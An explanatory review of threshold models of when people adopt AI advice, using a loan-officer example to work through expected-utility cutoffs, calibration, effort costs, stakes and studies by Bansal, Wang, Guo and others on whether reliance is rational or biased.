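# Threshold models of when people adopt AI advice, and whether reliance on AI is rational or biased

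## What a threshold rule for taking advice says

A threshold model of advice-taking describes when a person replaces their own answer with another's, here usually an AI's. The person adopts the advice if some quantity, such as how sure the AI is or how unsure they are themselves, passes a cutoff, and otherwise keeps their own answer. Computer scientists, psychologists and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) use these models to predict whether people will take advice. They also use them to judge whether people take advice well, but they disagree about how to make that judgment. Someone who seems to follow an AI too often may be biased, or may be making a sensible trade-off that the researcher has missed.

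### A loan application

Suppose an AI system recommends that a loan officer refuse an application and reports 80% confidence. She leans towards granting the loan and puts her own chance of being right at 70%. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, tested nearly this situation in an experiment. A person sees the AI's verdict and its confidence, then accepts or rejects the verdict. The person gains 1 if the final decision is right and loses a penalty β if it is wrong. Adoption means making the AI's suggestion the final decision in one particular case, so the officer adopts the suggestion if she refuses the loan.

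The AI's confidence, q, is the probability it reports that its own suggestion is right. The officer's self-confidence, p, is the probability she gives to her own unaided answer being right. The usefulness of either number depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. For example, 80% of the answers a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are correct. Neither the AI nor the officer is necessarily calibrated.

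She can then compare her options by expected utility, the average payoff of an action with each outcome weighted by its probability. With β set to 1, refusing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on the AI's figure, and granting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on her own, so she should refuse. But the two figures cannot both be right, since a loan that is 80% likely to deserve refusal is only 20% likely to deserve approval. They are two estimates of the same thing, and she needs to combine them. If they rest on independent evidence, and the two outcomes were equally likely to begin with, she can divide the AI's odds of 4 to 1 for refusal by her own odds of 7 to 3 for approval. This gives odds of 12 to 7 for refusal, or a probability of about 63%, so refusal is still the better choice, but by a smaller margin.

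We can learn little about the officer's habits from one case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures them with a reliance level, defined as the share of disagreements between person and AI in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. It leaves out agreements because nobody can tell from them whether she followed the AI or her own judgment. If she and the AI disagree on 50 applications and she goes with the AI on 30 of them, her reliance level is 60%. She over-relies if her level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

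Much of the earlier literature instead counted every accepted wrong suggestion as over-reliance and every rejected right one as under-reliance. Guo and colleagues object that this leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, yet by the case-by-case count, most of the loss came from wrong suggestions they had accepted. The objection seems right, because an officer who follows calibrated 80% advice will be wrong one time in five without having made any mistake of judgment.

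Computing a reliance level also requires knowing what the officer would have decided alone. Tejeda (2022) distinguishes a sequential design, in which people answer first and then see the advice, from a concurrent one, in which the advice is visible from the start. In a concurrent experiment, researchers have to infer what she would have answered without the advice.

### Three forms of the rule

In the simplest version, a person adopts the advice when the AI's confidence q is at least a cutoff t. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, used this rule for a person who either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and works the case out alone. Their model represents the extra time or thought that working alone takes as λ. The cutoff, derived in the next section, depends on λ, the penalty for errors and the person's own accuracy a. The model assumes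 the officer is equally accurate on every file, so she has a single cutoff. Real officers find some files easy and others hard, and Wang and colleagues call it simplistic to assume that people always accept once the AI's confidence is high enough.

A second version puts the cutoff on the person's own confidence. The person adopts the AI's answer when p is at or below t, and otherwise keeps their own. Mahmood, Lu and Yin modeled users with this rule in their 2024 paper, *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. An officer with a cutoff of 75% who is 70% sure of her own answer takes the AI's answer, whether the AI is 55% or 99% sure. Raising this cutoff increases adoption, whereas raising a cutoff on the AI's confidence reduces it.

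There is some evidence that self-confidence matters in its own right, which makes it less odd that the rule leaves out the AI's reliability. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) reports that self-confidence significantly influenced how likely people were to follow a recommendation, regardless of the AI's stated accuracy. The sharp cutoff has less support. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) cites growing evidence that reliance is more probabilistic, and in its model an unsure person adopts the advice only some of the time.

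Under the remaining version, a person adopts the AI's advice when its confidence, q, is greater than her own, p. The officer at 70% therefore adopts the advice of the AI at 80%. In a more general form, she adopts it when q − p exceeds some threshold t, which allows for a standing preference for her own judgement or the machine's. Wang and colleagues consider several ways a person might merge her estimate with the AI's, including averaging and the multiplication of odds used above. When there are two options and the parties disagree, both of these methods favour whichever side is more confident, so they lead to the same choice as comparing q with p. Averaging would leave the officer 55% sure that refusal is right, and multiplying odds would leave her 63% sure, so she refuses either way.

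In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people could ask an AI for advice on planning four events. People with more confidence in the AI asked more often, people with more confidence in themselves asked less often, and the two effects did not interact. This is roughly what we would expect if people compared their confidence in the AI with their confidence in themselves. But the study is weak evidence for a cutoff because it measured asking for advice, which comes before adopting it. Also, 126 of the 200 asked every time, so their behaviour cannot show where a cutoff would lie.

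*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence the AI displays. If so, the officer's 70% partly reflects what she has just read on the screen, so p and q are no longer independent when the rule compares them.

### When a cutoff is rational

A cutoff describes when a person adopts AI advice, but it doesn't show whether that cutoff is a good one. Two loan officers could both follow a threshold rule perfectly, one adopting the AI's advice whenever it is at least 60% sure and the other only when it is at least 95% sure. Suppose each officer is right 75% of the time alone, deciding alone takes no extra effort, and a right decision gains one point while a wrong one loses one. The best cutoff is then 75%, because above that the AI is more likely to be right than the officer. The first officer's cutoff is too low and the second's is too high. On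 a file where the AI is 85% sure, the second officer decides for herself and expects 0.5 points, when adopting the advice would have raised that to 0.7.

Calling a cutoff rational adds the claim that it maximizes the officer's expected utility. We can't tell whether it does just by watching her, because the answer depends on what she believes and what she cares about. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that the user picks the action with the highest expected utility and that the user trusts the AI's stated confidence as accurate. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

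People may depart from the rational cutoff because their beliefs are wrong. The officer may weigh gains and losses properly but use the wrong probabilities, perhaps because she wrongly thinks she is right 90% of the time. Her payoffs may also differ from those the researcher assumed. She may fear a reprimand for a bad loan more than she values a bonus for a good one, or dislike being seen to rely on a machine. Her choice is then rational given her own payoffs, and the error is in the researcher's model. Finally, she may not be weighing payoffs at all. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that most earlier models treat reliance as cost-benefit analysis, when an emotion such as trust often drives it. Its model, in which trust changes over time, predicted people's behaviour better than the alternatives it was tested against.

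The biases that come up most often in this literature can be sorted the same way.

| Bias | What it means | Where the departure lies |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Rating one's own answers as likelier to be right than they are | Beliefs |
| Correlation neglect | Treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence | Beliefs |
| Algorithm aversion | Turning down an algorithm's advice even where it is the more accurate | Payoffs, if a machine's mistake feels worse than one's own |
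| Anchoring | The pull of the first answer seen on the final judgment | Choice without weighing |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's output in place of looking for and weighing other evidence | Choice without weighing |

Some of these placements are debatable. Algorithm aversion could equally come from a low opinion of the algorithm, which would make it a matter of belief. Automation bias is the most contested, because skipping the checking saves effort, which is a payoff. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after the automatic navigation malfunctioned and let the ship run aground. Saving effort would not justify that failure, but it might justify skipping the checks on a routine loan file.

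Correlation neglect is harmful mostly when people agree with the AI. Suppose the officer had also favoured refusal, at 70%, with the AI at 80%. Multiplying the odds would make her about 90% sure. If both opinions come largely from the same credit score, the second adds little and she ought to stay near 80%. She refuses the loan in either case, but at 90% she may skip a phone call to the applicant's employer that she would have made at 80%.

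Distinguishing these cases matters because they call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that a person who misjudges the AI's accuracy may only need to see how it did on past cases. For someone who knows how accurate it is and still chooses badly, they suggest better incentives or an interface that makes people think before they answer. Accuracy figures would not change the decision of an officer whose real worry is a reprimand.

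### Where the models come from

Threshold models are older than AI advisers. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied people who monitor automated alarms in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They treated the alarm and the person as two noisy detectors with partly correlated inputs, and asked how well the pair performs. Engineers usually set an alarm's threshold at the best value for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not best for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person responds to the alarm.

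In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed that the person also has a cutoff, and moves it. When the alarm sounds, the operator needs less evidence of her own to declare a problem, and when it stays silent she needs more. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, review later tests, which found that people shift their cutoffs in the right direction but by less than they should. They also caution that any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the aid will produce such a shift, so the shift alone does not prove that anyone is adjusting a cutoff. This caution applies to every model in the field. In their own experiments, participants judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The participants benefited far less from the aid than an ideal decision-maker would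 have.

The comparison rule goes back to work on process control. In Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (published with Neville Moray as a 1994 article of the same name), operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand each of three controls to an automatic controller. Their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control together tracked when they handed over. A statistical model built on trust, self-confidence and a fixed lean for each operator, which is the t in q − p > t, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same pattern in a simulated warehouse and a ship-detection task. Patton also reviewed the wider literature and concluded that trust alone is only loosely tied to use,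 which is some reason to keep self-confidence in the model.

Joachim Meyer's work on warnings showed that the departures can persist. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a visual detection task with a warning light that was informative for some and worthless for others. The students adjusted only partly to the light's quality and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Meyer also distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which is holding back when none comes. This sense of reliance is narrower than the reliance level defined above. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later described how an ideal operator would respond to a warning and which features of tasks and people also affect the response.

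Psychologists who studied advice between people found the opposite tendency. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, reported that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured this discount. Thirty students estimated the dates of historical events, saw another student's estimate, and could then revise their own. On average they moved 27% of the way towards the advice, when moving about 44% would have been best.

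Yaniv attributes this to people being able to inspect their own reasons but not the adviser's. He adds that the students seem to have overrated their own knowledge, which would mean the discount came from wrong beliefs. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, suggests instead that people bring to the laboratory habits from a world in which trusting too easily can lead to large losses, even if trusting more would have earned them more in the experiment. The discount did little harm in any case, since moving a further 17% of the way towards the advice on every question would have cut the students' errors by only 3% to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

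Under a threshold rule, a person either adopts the advice or does not, and cannot move part of the way toward it. After experiments with more than 1,100 online workers, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) combined a threshold with partial movement in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* In their model, a person first decides whether to heed the advice at all, and then how far to move. Beliefs about whether people or AI do better at the task affected the first decision. Once people decided to heed the advice, they used it in much the same way whether it came from an AI or from other people.

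## A cutoff derived from expected utility: Bansal and colleagues, 2021

Bansal and colleagues (2021) derived the cutoff that maximizes expected utility for a person who adopts an AI's suggestion whenever the AI's confidence q reaches that cutoff. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, while solving the case alone takes effort that lowers utility by λ. With 1 point for a right decision and a penalty of β for a wrong one, the payoffs are as follows.

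| | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

If the stated confidence is accurate, an accepted answer is right with probability q. Accepting is therefore worth, on average,

q − (1 − q)β = (1 + β)q − β.

The person's own answer is right with probability a, and the effort cost comes off whether it is right or wrong. Solving is worth

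a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ.

A rational person accepts when accepting is worth at least as much as solving:

(1 + β)q − β ≥ (1 + β)a − β − λ.

Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the cutoff t. If solving takes no effort, t equals a, and effort lowers it. Since 1 + β is the gap in points between a right decision and a wrong one, λ/(1 + β) is how much accuracy the person will give up to avoid the work.

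Suppose the loan officer is right 75% of the time alone and β is 1. If working through a file herself subtracts 0.1 points from her utility, her cutoff falls from 75% to 70%, so she now accepts the AI's recommendation when its confidence is 72%. Accepting lowers her expected accuracy by three percentage points, a loss of 0.06 points, but avoids the 0.1-point deduction.

### How effort and stakes move the cutoff

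In most of their calculations, Bansal and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and β to 1. A person who never makes a mistake then has a cutoff of 0.75, because saving half a point of effort is worth up to a one-in-four chance of error. For a person with an accuracy of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.55.

At an accuracy of 0.7, the cutoff is 0.45. A two-way classifier's confidence can't fall below this, because an AI choosing between "grant" and "refuse" always has at least 50% confidence in the option it recommends. Otherwise it would recommend the other one. A rational person in this case therefore accepts every recommendation, even one no better than a coin toss. Accepting that recommendation is worth 0 on average, while solving the problem is worth 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1.

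Someone watching this person accept every recommendation would probably suspect automation bias, but the rule predicts the same behaviour without any bias. It does so only because it deducts half a point for the effort of solving a case, which is half the reward for a right answer. Bansal and colleagues chose that figure without measuring it in anyone. If the deduction were 0.05 points, the same person would have a cutoff of 0.675 and would work through many of the cases. We therefore need to know how much the person really minds the effort before we can call accepting every recommendation rational.

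As the penalty for a mistake, β, grows, effort has less influence on the cutoff. For the person who never errs, raising β from 1 to 5 moves the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.92. With very large penalties, the cutoff approaches the person's own accuracy.

### What changes when the assumptions go

The derivation rests on five assumptions:

- The person can only accept or solve.
- Errors are costly.
- Solving takes effort.
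- The person is equally accurate on every case.
- The person is rational and trusts the AI's stated confidence.

Bansal and colleagues' model lets people only accept the AI's answer or solve the task themselves, but people often do something in between, such as accepting a draft after checking it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) let a worker hand a case to the AI and choose how much effort to spend checking the answer. A worker who finds an error redoes the case. For any given amount of checking, the worker's expected utility changes linearly with the share of cases handed over, so the best share is either all or none. Workers therefore switch abruptly between doing everything by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them. A small difference in how well they spot errors can decide which they choose.

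In one of their examples, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, while success earns 8 points and failure loses 6. A worker too poor at spotting errors to gain from checking does every case by hand as long as each takes less than 1.4 points of effort. Above that cutoff, the worker hands every case to the AI, and accuracy drops from 75% to 65%. The formula of Bansal and colleagues gives the same cutoff, since 0.75 − 1.4/14 = 0.65.

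Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measures checking in minutes. In his main example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and a missed error loses the user 600 minutes later. The best policy is to keep checking until the chance of a missed error falls to about 0.85%. This takes about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 if it is wrong 2% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the user therefore spends less time checking but misses just as many errors, until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

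In the same model, a worker who thinks a fairly unreliable AI errs one-tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs, not on people. Reviewers given the understated error rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate. They also checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing, switching close to the break-even point. The model predicts a gradual change, so this behavior looked more like following a cutoff.

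A single penalty β counts all mistakes equally. A bad loan usually costs a bank more than a lost customer, so the bank should require more confidence from the AI to accept "grant" than to accept "refuse". With different penalties, the rule is still a confidence cutoff, but each recommendation has its own.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, generalize the rule to any reward for a right answer. The effort term becomes λ divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty, which is zero only if λ is zero. They call the acceptance this term causes overreliance, because a person may follow an AI that is less accurate than that person.

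The officer relies on the AI too much if only the bank's losses count. If her effort counts too, a rational decision-maker in her place would also accept its advice, so her reliance is not too high. The bank can align her payoffs with its own by paying her a bonus for each file she solves alone and gets right. Holstein and colleagues show that a bonus of λ/a puts the cutoff back at a, which is 0.13 points per file for the officer with λ at 0.1. In their experiment with 180 people, bonuses made participants accept the AI's advice less often.

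**Uniform accuracy.** Suppose the officer is right on 95% of files from salaried applicants and 65% of files from the self-employed. With λ at 0.1 and β at 1, her cutoffs should be 90% and 60%. If she uses her average accuracy of 80% for both groups, her cutoff is 75%. She then accepts the AI's advice too often on salaried files and decides too many of the self-employed files herself.

Her accuracy may also vary from file to file in ways that she can sense. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study a person who forms a view before seeing the AI's confidence. They prove that the best policy is still a cutoff on the AI's confidence, but the cutoff depends on the person's own confidence. The proof requires what they call perfect alignment, which means that if both the person and the AI are more confident of default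 on one group of loans than on a second, default must be at least as likely in the first group. Comparing q with p is a special case, in which an officer who is 70% sure of repayment refuses only if the AI is more than 70% sure of default.

Alignment also makes the policy easier to learn. The officer needs just one cutoff for each level of her own confidence, whereas without alignment she may have to learn what to do for every combination of her confidence and the AI's.

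But these cutoffs apply to a different decision from the original one. By the time the officer has a considered view of a file, she has already done most of the work that accepting the AI's advice would have saved. The rule of Bansal and colleagues suits someone deciding whether to open the file at all, while rules that use self-confidence, including those with a cutoff on self-confidence alone, suit someone who has at least glanced through it.

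Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence but is right only 65% of the time. If the officer with a 70% cutoff trusts the reported figure, it is rational for her to accept the AI's advice, because she expects 0.6 points. But her belief about the AI's accuracy is wrong, and accepting actually yields an average of 0.3 points, compared with 0.4 if she had solved the problem herself.

Calibration would fix that error, but a cutoff on calibrated confidence can still fail if the person has information of their own, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They point out that the cutoff is optimal if the person uses nothing else.

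For example, suppose a bank wants to grant loans only when repayment is at least 85% likely. The AI gives some applicants a 60% chance of repaying and others 80%, and both figures are calibrated. The loan officer also forms her own opinion of applicants by phoning their employers. In the 60% group, the half she likes repay 90% of the time and the half she dislikes repay 30% of the time. In the 80% group, applicants repay 80% of the time whether she likes them or not. She should therefore grant loans to the applicants she likes in the 60% group and refuse everyone else, including the whole 80% group. She can't do this under any policy of relying on the AI more as its confidence rises.

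As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In data from four decision tasks, people tended to make better decisions in tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. But other differences between the tasks could explain this result.

Bansal and colleagues suggest relaxing the rationality assumption by letting the person accept with some probability below 1 when the AI's confidence is above the cutoff. Take a person who never errs, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, and an AI that is 90% sure. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.8 points, and solving has 0.5. If the person accepts only 80% of the time, the average is 0.74, which is 0.06 points per case lower than if they always accepted.

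Bansal and colleagues describe the chance that the user doesn't accept the AI's recommendation as the probability that the user is irrational. That seems hasty, since an officer who rejects a confident recommendation may have noticed something in the file that the AI missed. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) models whether people accept advice without judging whether their choice is rational. It assigns each case its own probability that the person will accept advice contradicting their first answer, and trains the AI to do well on the cases where acceptance is likely.

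### Training an AI for a user who follows the rule

Bansal and colleagues derived the cutoff to train better AI advisers. If users ignore the AI whenever its confidence is below 75%, its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the final decisions. The most accurate AI might therefore not be the best partner, because a less accurate one could lead to better decisions if it is more accurate on the cases where users accept its advice.

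They compared standard training, which optimizes for accuracy, with training that optimizes for the expected utility of the person and AI together. Instead of human participants, they used a simulated user who never erred and applied the 0.75 cutoff. The experiments covered two artificial datasets, called Scenario1 and Moons, and four real ones: German credit records, credit-risk data from the company FICO, criminal reoffending records, and MIMIC, a set of hospital records used to predict patients' deaths. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each dataset, which gave 12 comparisons.

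Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12, and the AI's own accuracy fell in 11. But the researchers also counted utility from actual outcomes, by checking whether each final decision was right and paying out the points in the payoff table. By this count, utility fell in 9 of the 12. These are four of the results for the linear classifier, before and after the new training:

| Dataset | AI accuracy | Expected utility | Utility from actual outcomes |
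|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| FICO | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

Scenario1, which the researchers built to illustrate their idea, gave the results they hoped for. The FICO and reoffending results were 0.5, which is what a perfect person earns by solving every case alone. The AI had learned to be unsure about everything, so the simulated user always ignored it. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that AI advice may not be worth having in some settings. But the original FICO classifier had a utility of 0.575 based on actual outcomes, which is higher than 0.5, so its advice was helping.

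Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to a known problem in machine learning, in which improving the quantity used for training does not improve the quantity people care about. To rule out a failure of the training procedure, they exhaustively searched simple classifiers with two inputs each. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but utility from actual outcomes still fell on five.

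Part of the gap arises because their formula scores an accepted answer by the probability the AI gave to the true answer, as though a user who accepts a 75% recommendation followed it only 75% of the time. For a calibrated AI at 75%, this gives an average score of 0.25. Accepting actually has an expected utility of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same as solving, which is why the cutoff is 75%. Under the formula, accepting scores lower than solving until the AI is about 85% sure, so training can lose useful advice between 75% and 85%.

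The formula also rewards overconfidence, although Bansal and colleagues say it encourages calibrated beliefs. An AI that is right 80% of the time scores 0.36 on average if it reports 80% confidence, and 0.6 if it reports 100%. This is a problem because the method's simulated users accept the stated confidence as accurate.

The gains in expected utility were larger for less accurate users, who have more use for advice. On the FICO data, the linear classifier gained 0.133 when the simulated user was right 80% of the time, compared with 0.013 when the user was always right. Higher penalties for errors mostly shrank the gains, and on MIMIC the gains disappeared once β reached 5.

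Bansal and colleagues warn that even where the method works, the policy "can be dangerous" in real-world settings. A user who accepts every confident answer without thinking may give the AI responsibility that should stay with a person. The user will also find it hard to notice when new cases differ from the AI's training data and its confidence becomes unreliable. The expected-utility calculation cannot account for this because it assumes q is correct.

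### When a more accurate AI leads to worse decisions

A better AI can lower the share of correct decisions even under the original rule. The officer in the earlier example is right 75% of the time and has a cutoff of 70%. If the AI's calibrated confidence on a type of file rises from 69% to 71%, she starts accepting its advice and is right on 71% of those files instead of 75%. She is still better off because of the effort she saves.

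Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, found a similar drop in a model with no penalty for effort. The drop comes from blame, because the decision-maker wants to be right but finds it worse to be wrong alone than to be wrong together with the AI. They cite a 2024 study of tennis umpires by Almog and colleagues, which estimated that being overruled by AI is a large psychological burden.

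In their numerical example, one outcome has a 60% chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and the person's judgment is right 80% of the time. Suppose the likelier outcome is repayment, and the officer earns 1 point for a right decision, loses 1 if she and the AI are both wrong, and loses 3 if she alone is wrong. If the AI is slightly less than 75% accurate, she does best by refusing the loan only when both she and the AI expect default. She then gets about 81% of decisions right, more than she or the AI would alone.

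Suppose the AI expects default and she expects repayment. With the AI at 75% accuracy, the combined evidence makes repayment 67% likely. If she grants the loan, she has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 3, for an average of −0.33. If she refuses, she has a one-third chance of gaining 1 and a two-thirds chance of losing 1, which also averages −0.33. With a slightly more accurate AI, refusing becomes the better choice, although she still thinks the applicant will probably repay. Above that point she follows the AI on every file, and her share of correct decisions drops from 81% to 75%. The AI would need to reach 81% accuracy for her to do as well as she did before.

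Lagziel and Tsodikovich also describe the reverse case, in which people earn extra credit for being right when the AI is wrong. A small rise in a person's own skill can then make them start ignoring the AI, with the same fall from 81% to 75%. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find a decline even without blame or credit, because people put in less effort as an unreliable AI becomes more capable.

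The sudden drop in the loan example disappears if the officer is penalized no more for being wrong on her own than for being wrong with the AI. She would then keep using her own reading until the AI was about 86% accurate, when following it would give her just as many correct decisions. So if a bank punishes staff more for mistakes made by overruling the AI than for mistakes made by following it, upgrading the AI could make the bank's decisions worse, even if its staff are perfectly rational.

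## Loan decisions at low and high stakes: a test of the expected-utility rule

Bansal and colleagues derived their cutoff without testing it on people. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested a closely related rule on 404 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 40 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. For each loan, workers saw seven facts, such as the interest rate and the applicant's income and credit score, along with an AI's prediction of whether the applicant would default and the AI's confidence in that prediction. They then accepted or rejected the prediction. The researchers had calibrated the AI's confidence and told the workers so. Workers got no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn during the task how good the AI was.

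Workers earned 10 points for a right decision. For a wrong one, the 190 workers in the low-stakes group lost 5 points (β = 0.5) and the 214 in the high-stakes group lost 20 (β = 2). At 400 points to the dollar, a right decision was worth 2.5 cents and the larger penalty was 5 cents.

Workers did not give their own opinion of a loan before seeing the AI's, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate it. They had 211 other people judge loans without an AI and state their confidence, then trained a neural network to predict the average person's verdict and confidence from the facts about a loan. The network predicted the average verdict correctly for about 78% of loans. p therefore estimates what a typical person would think of a loan, and it is the same for both groups.

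### Why the stakes should not matter

There are only two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's prediction means giving the opposite one. Let b be the worker's belief, after considering everything, that the AI is right. Accepting is worth (1 + β)b − β, as in the derivation of Bansal and colleagues but with b in place of q. Rejecting is worth

(1 − b) − bβ = 1 − (1 + β)b.

Accepting is at least as good when 2(1 + β)b ≥ 1 + β, which simplifies to b ≥ 1/2. The penalty cancels because accepting and rejecting carry the same reward and the same penalty. For example, these are the expected payoffs for a worker who thinks the AI is 60% likely to be right:

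| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Reject | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The high-stakes worker expects to lose points either way, but fewer by accepting the AI's advice. This holds even for a worker who minds losing points more than they enjoy winning them, because they just act as if β were larger.

A worker who relies only on the AI's stated confidence should accept every prediction, since that confidence is never below 50%. A worker who also considers their own opinion should sometimes reject a prediction, but the penalty for mistakes should not affect when they do so.

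### The search for a model

Wang and colleagues tested whether workers followed this rule. They built models from interchangeable parts and compared how well each combination predicted the choices of workers whose data they had not used for fitting.

One part calculates utility. Plain expected utility uses the belief b as it stands. The alternative comes from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, in which people distort probabilities. It replaces b with

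w(b) = b^k / (b^k + (1 − b)^k).

If k is 1, beliefs aren't distorted. A k above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 100%, and a k below 1 pulls them towards 50%. For example, a worker treats a 70% chance as 84% if k is 2, and as 60% if k is 0.5. But w(1/2) is 1/2 whatever k is, so the distortion changes how much better one action looks than the other without moving the cutoff.

Another part forms the belief b. Some models used only the AI's confidence, while others merged it with the worker's own judgment in one of four ways. Two of these are averaging and multiplying the odds (known as naive Bayes), which left the loan officer 55% and 63% sure that refusal was right. The other two start from the multiplied odds:

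- **Weighted mean log-odds** takes their square root, which would leave the officer 57% sure.
- **Adjusted naive Bayes** raises them to a power γ between 0 and 1, which the researchers fit to the data. A lower γ means that both opinions count for less.

The last part turns utilities into a choice. Workers might take the better action with a fixed probability, or take it more often the better it is, or sometimes repeat their previous action regardless of utility. In the graded version, the chance of accepting is

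1 / (1 + exp(−δ(1 + β)(2b − 1))),

where δ is the worker's sensitivity to differences in utility. Here β does not cancel. Higher stakes make the worker more consistent, so they accept more often when b is above 1/2 and less often when it is below, but the tipping point stays at 1/2. Some models also raised the chance of accepting when the worker's own judgment agreed with the AI's and lowered it when they disagreed, with a larger change for a more confident worker.

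The best model that ignored the worker's own judgment assumed a fixed probability of taking the better action. Accepting always looks better in these models, so this model predicts the same acceptance rate for every loan. The model did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no theory of how people decide. The estimated chance of repeating the previous action was zero, which suggests that workers decided case by case rather than from a settled trust or distrust of the AI.

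Adding the worker's own judgment at the choice stage improved every model, and adding it at the belief stage improved every model with graded choice. The best models used it at both stages, merged opinions by adjusted naive Bayes, and matched logistic regression. This is good evidence that workers don't decide by a cutoff on the AI's confidence alone.

A worker who has already merged their own judgment into b has no reason to count it again when choosing, so it is odd that including it a second time helps. Workers may be biased towards their own opinions, as Yaniv found students were when estimating dates. But adjusted naive Bayes gives the worker's and the AI's opinions equal weight, so the second adjustment may only correct for workers who weigh them unequally, and unequal weighting can be sensible.

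### Lower trust at high stakes

Wang and colleagues then fitted their best model to each group separately and estimated k at 1.99 in the low-stakes group and 0.63 in the high-stakes group. With these values, a merged belief of 70% becomes 84% at low stakes and 63% at high stakes. For most combinations of AI confidence and the worker's own judgment, the model estimated a lower final belief that the AI was right for high-stakes workers than for low-stakes workers. The gap was widest when the AI was fairly unsure and the worker had no clear opinion. High-stakes workers also relied more on their own judgment when choosing.

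This looks like a bias, because a worker's belief about whether an applicant will default shouldn't depend on what the worker loses by getting it wrong. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that workers distort probabilities. Wang and colleagues note that, once the models included workers' own judgment, the choice of base utility model made no significant difference to fit. Plain expected utility predicted the choices about as well as models with distorted probabilities.

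This is partly because adjusted naive Bayes raises the combined odds to the power γ, and the distortion then raises the result to the power k. Only the product of k and γ affects the final belief, so doubling k and halving γ gives the same predictions. The expected-utility version fixes k at 1 but can still adjust γ, so it is the same model unless the product exceeds 1. The estimates of k alone therefore aren't enough to conclude that workers exaggerated probabilities at low stakes and flattened them at high stakes.

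That objection doesn't apply to the drop in the final belief, because the belief depends on the product, but another objection does. Going from low to high stakes doubles 1 + β in the formula for graded choice, from 1.5 to 3. If the workers ignored the penalty and behaved identically in both groups, the model would have to halve either their sensitivity δ or the distance of their beliefs from 50% to fit them. Some of the apparent loss of trust could therefore come from workers who paid no attention to the stakes.

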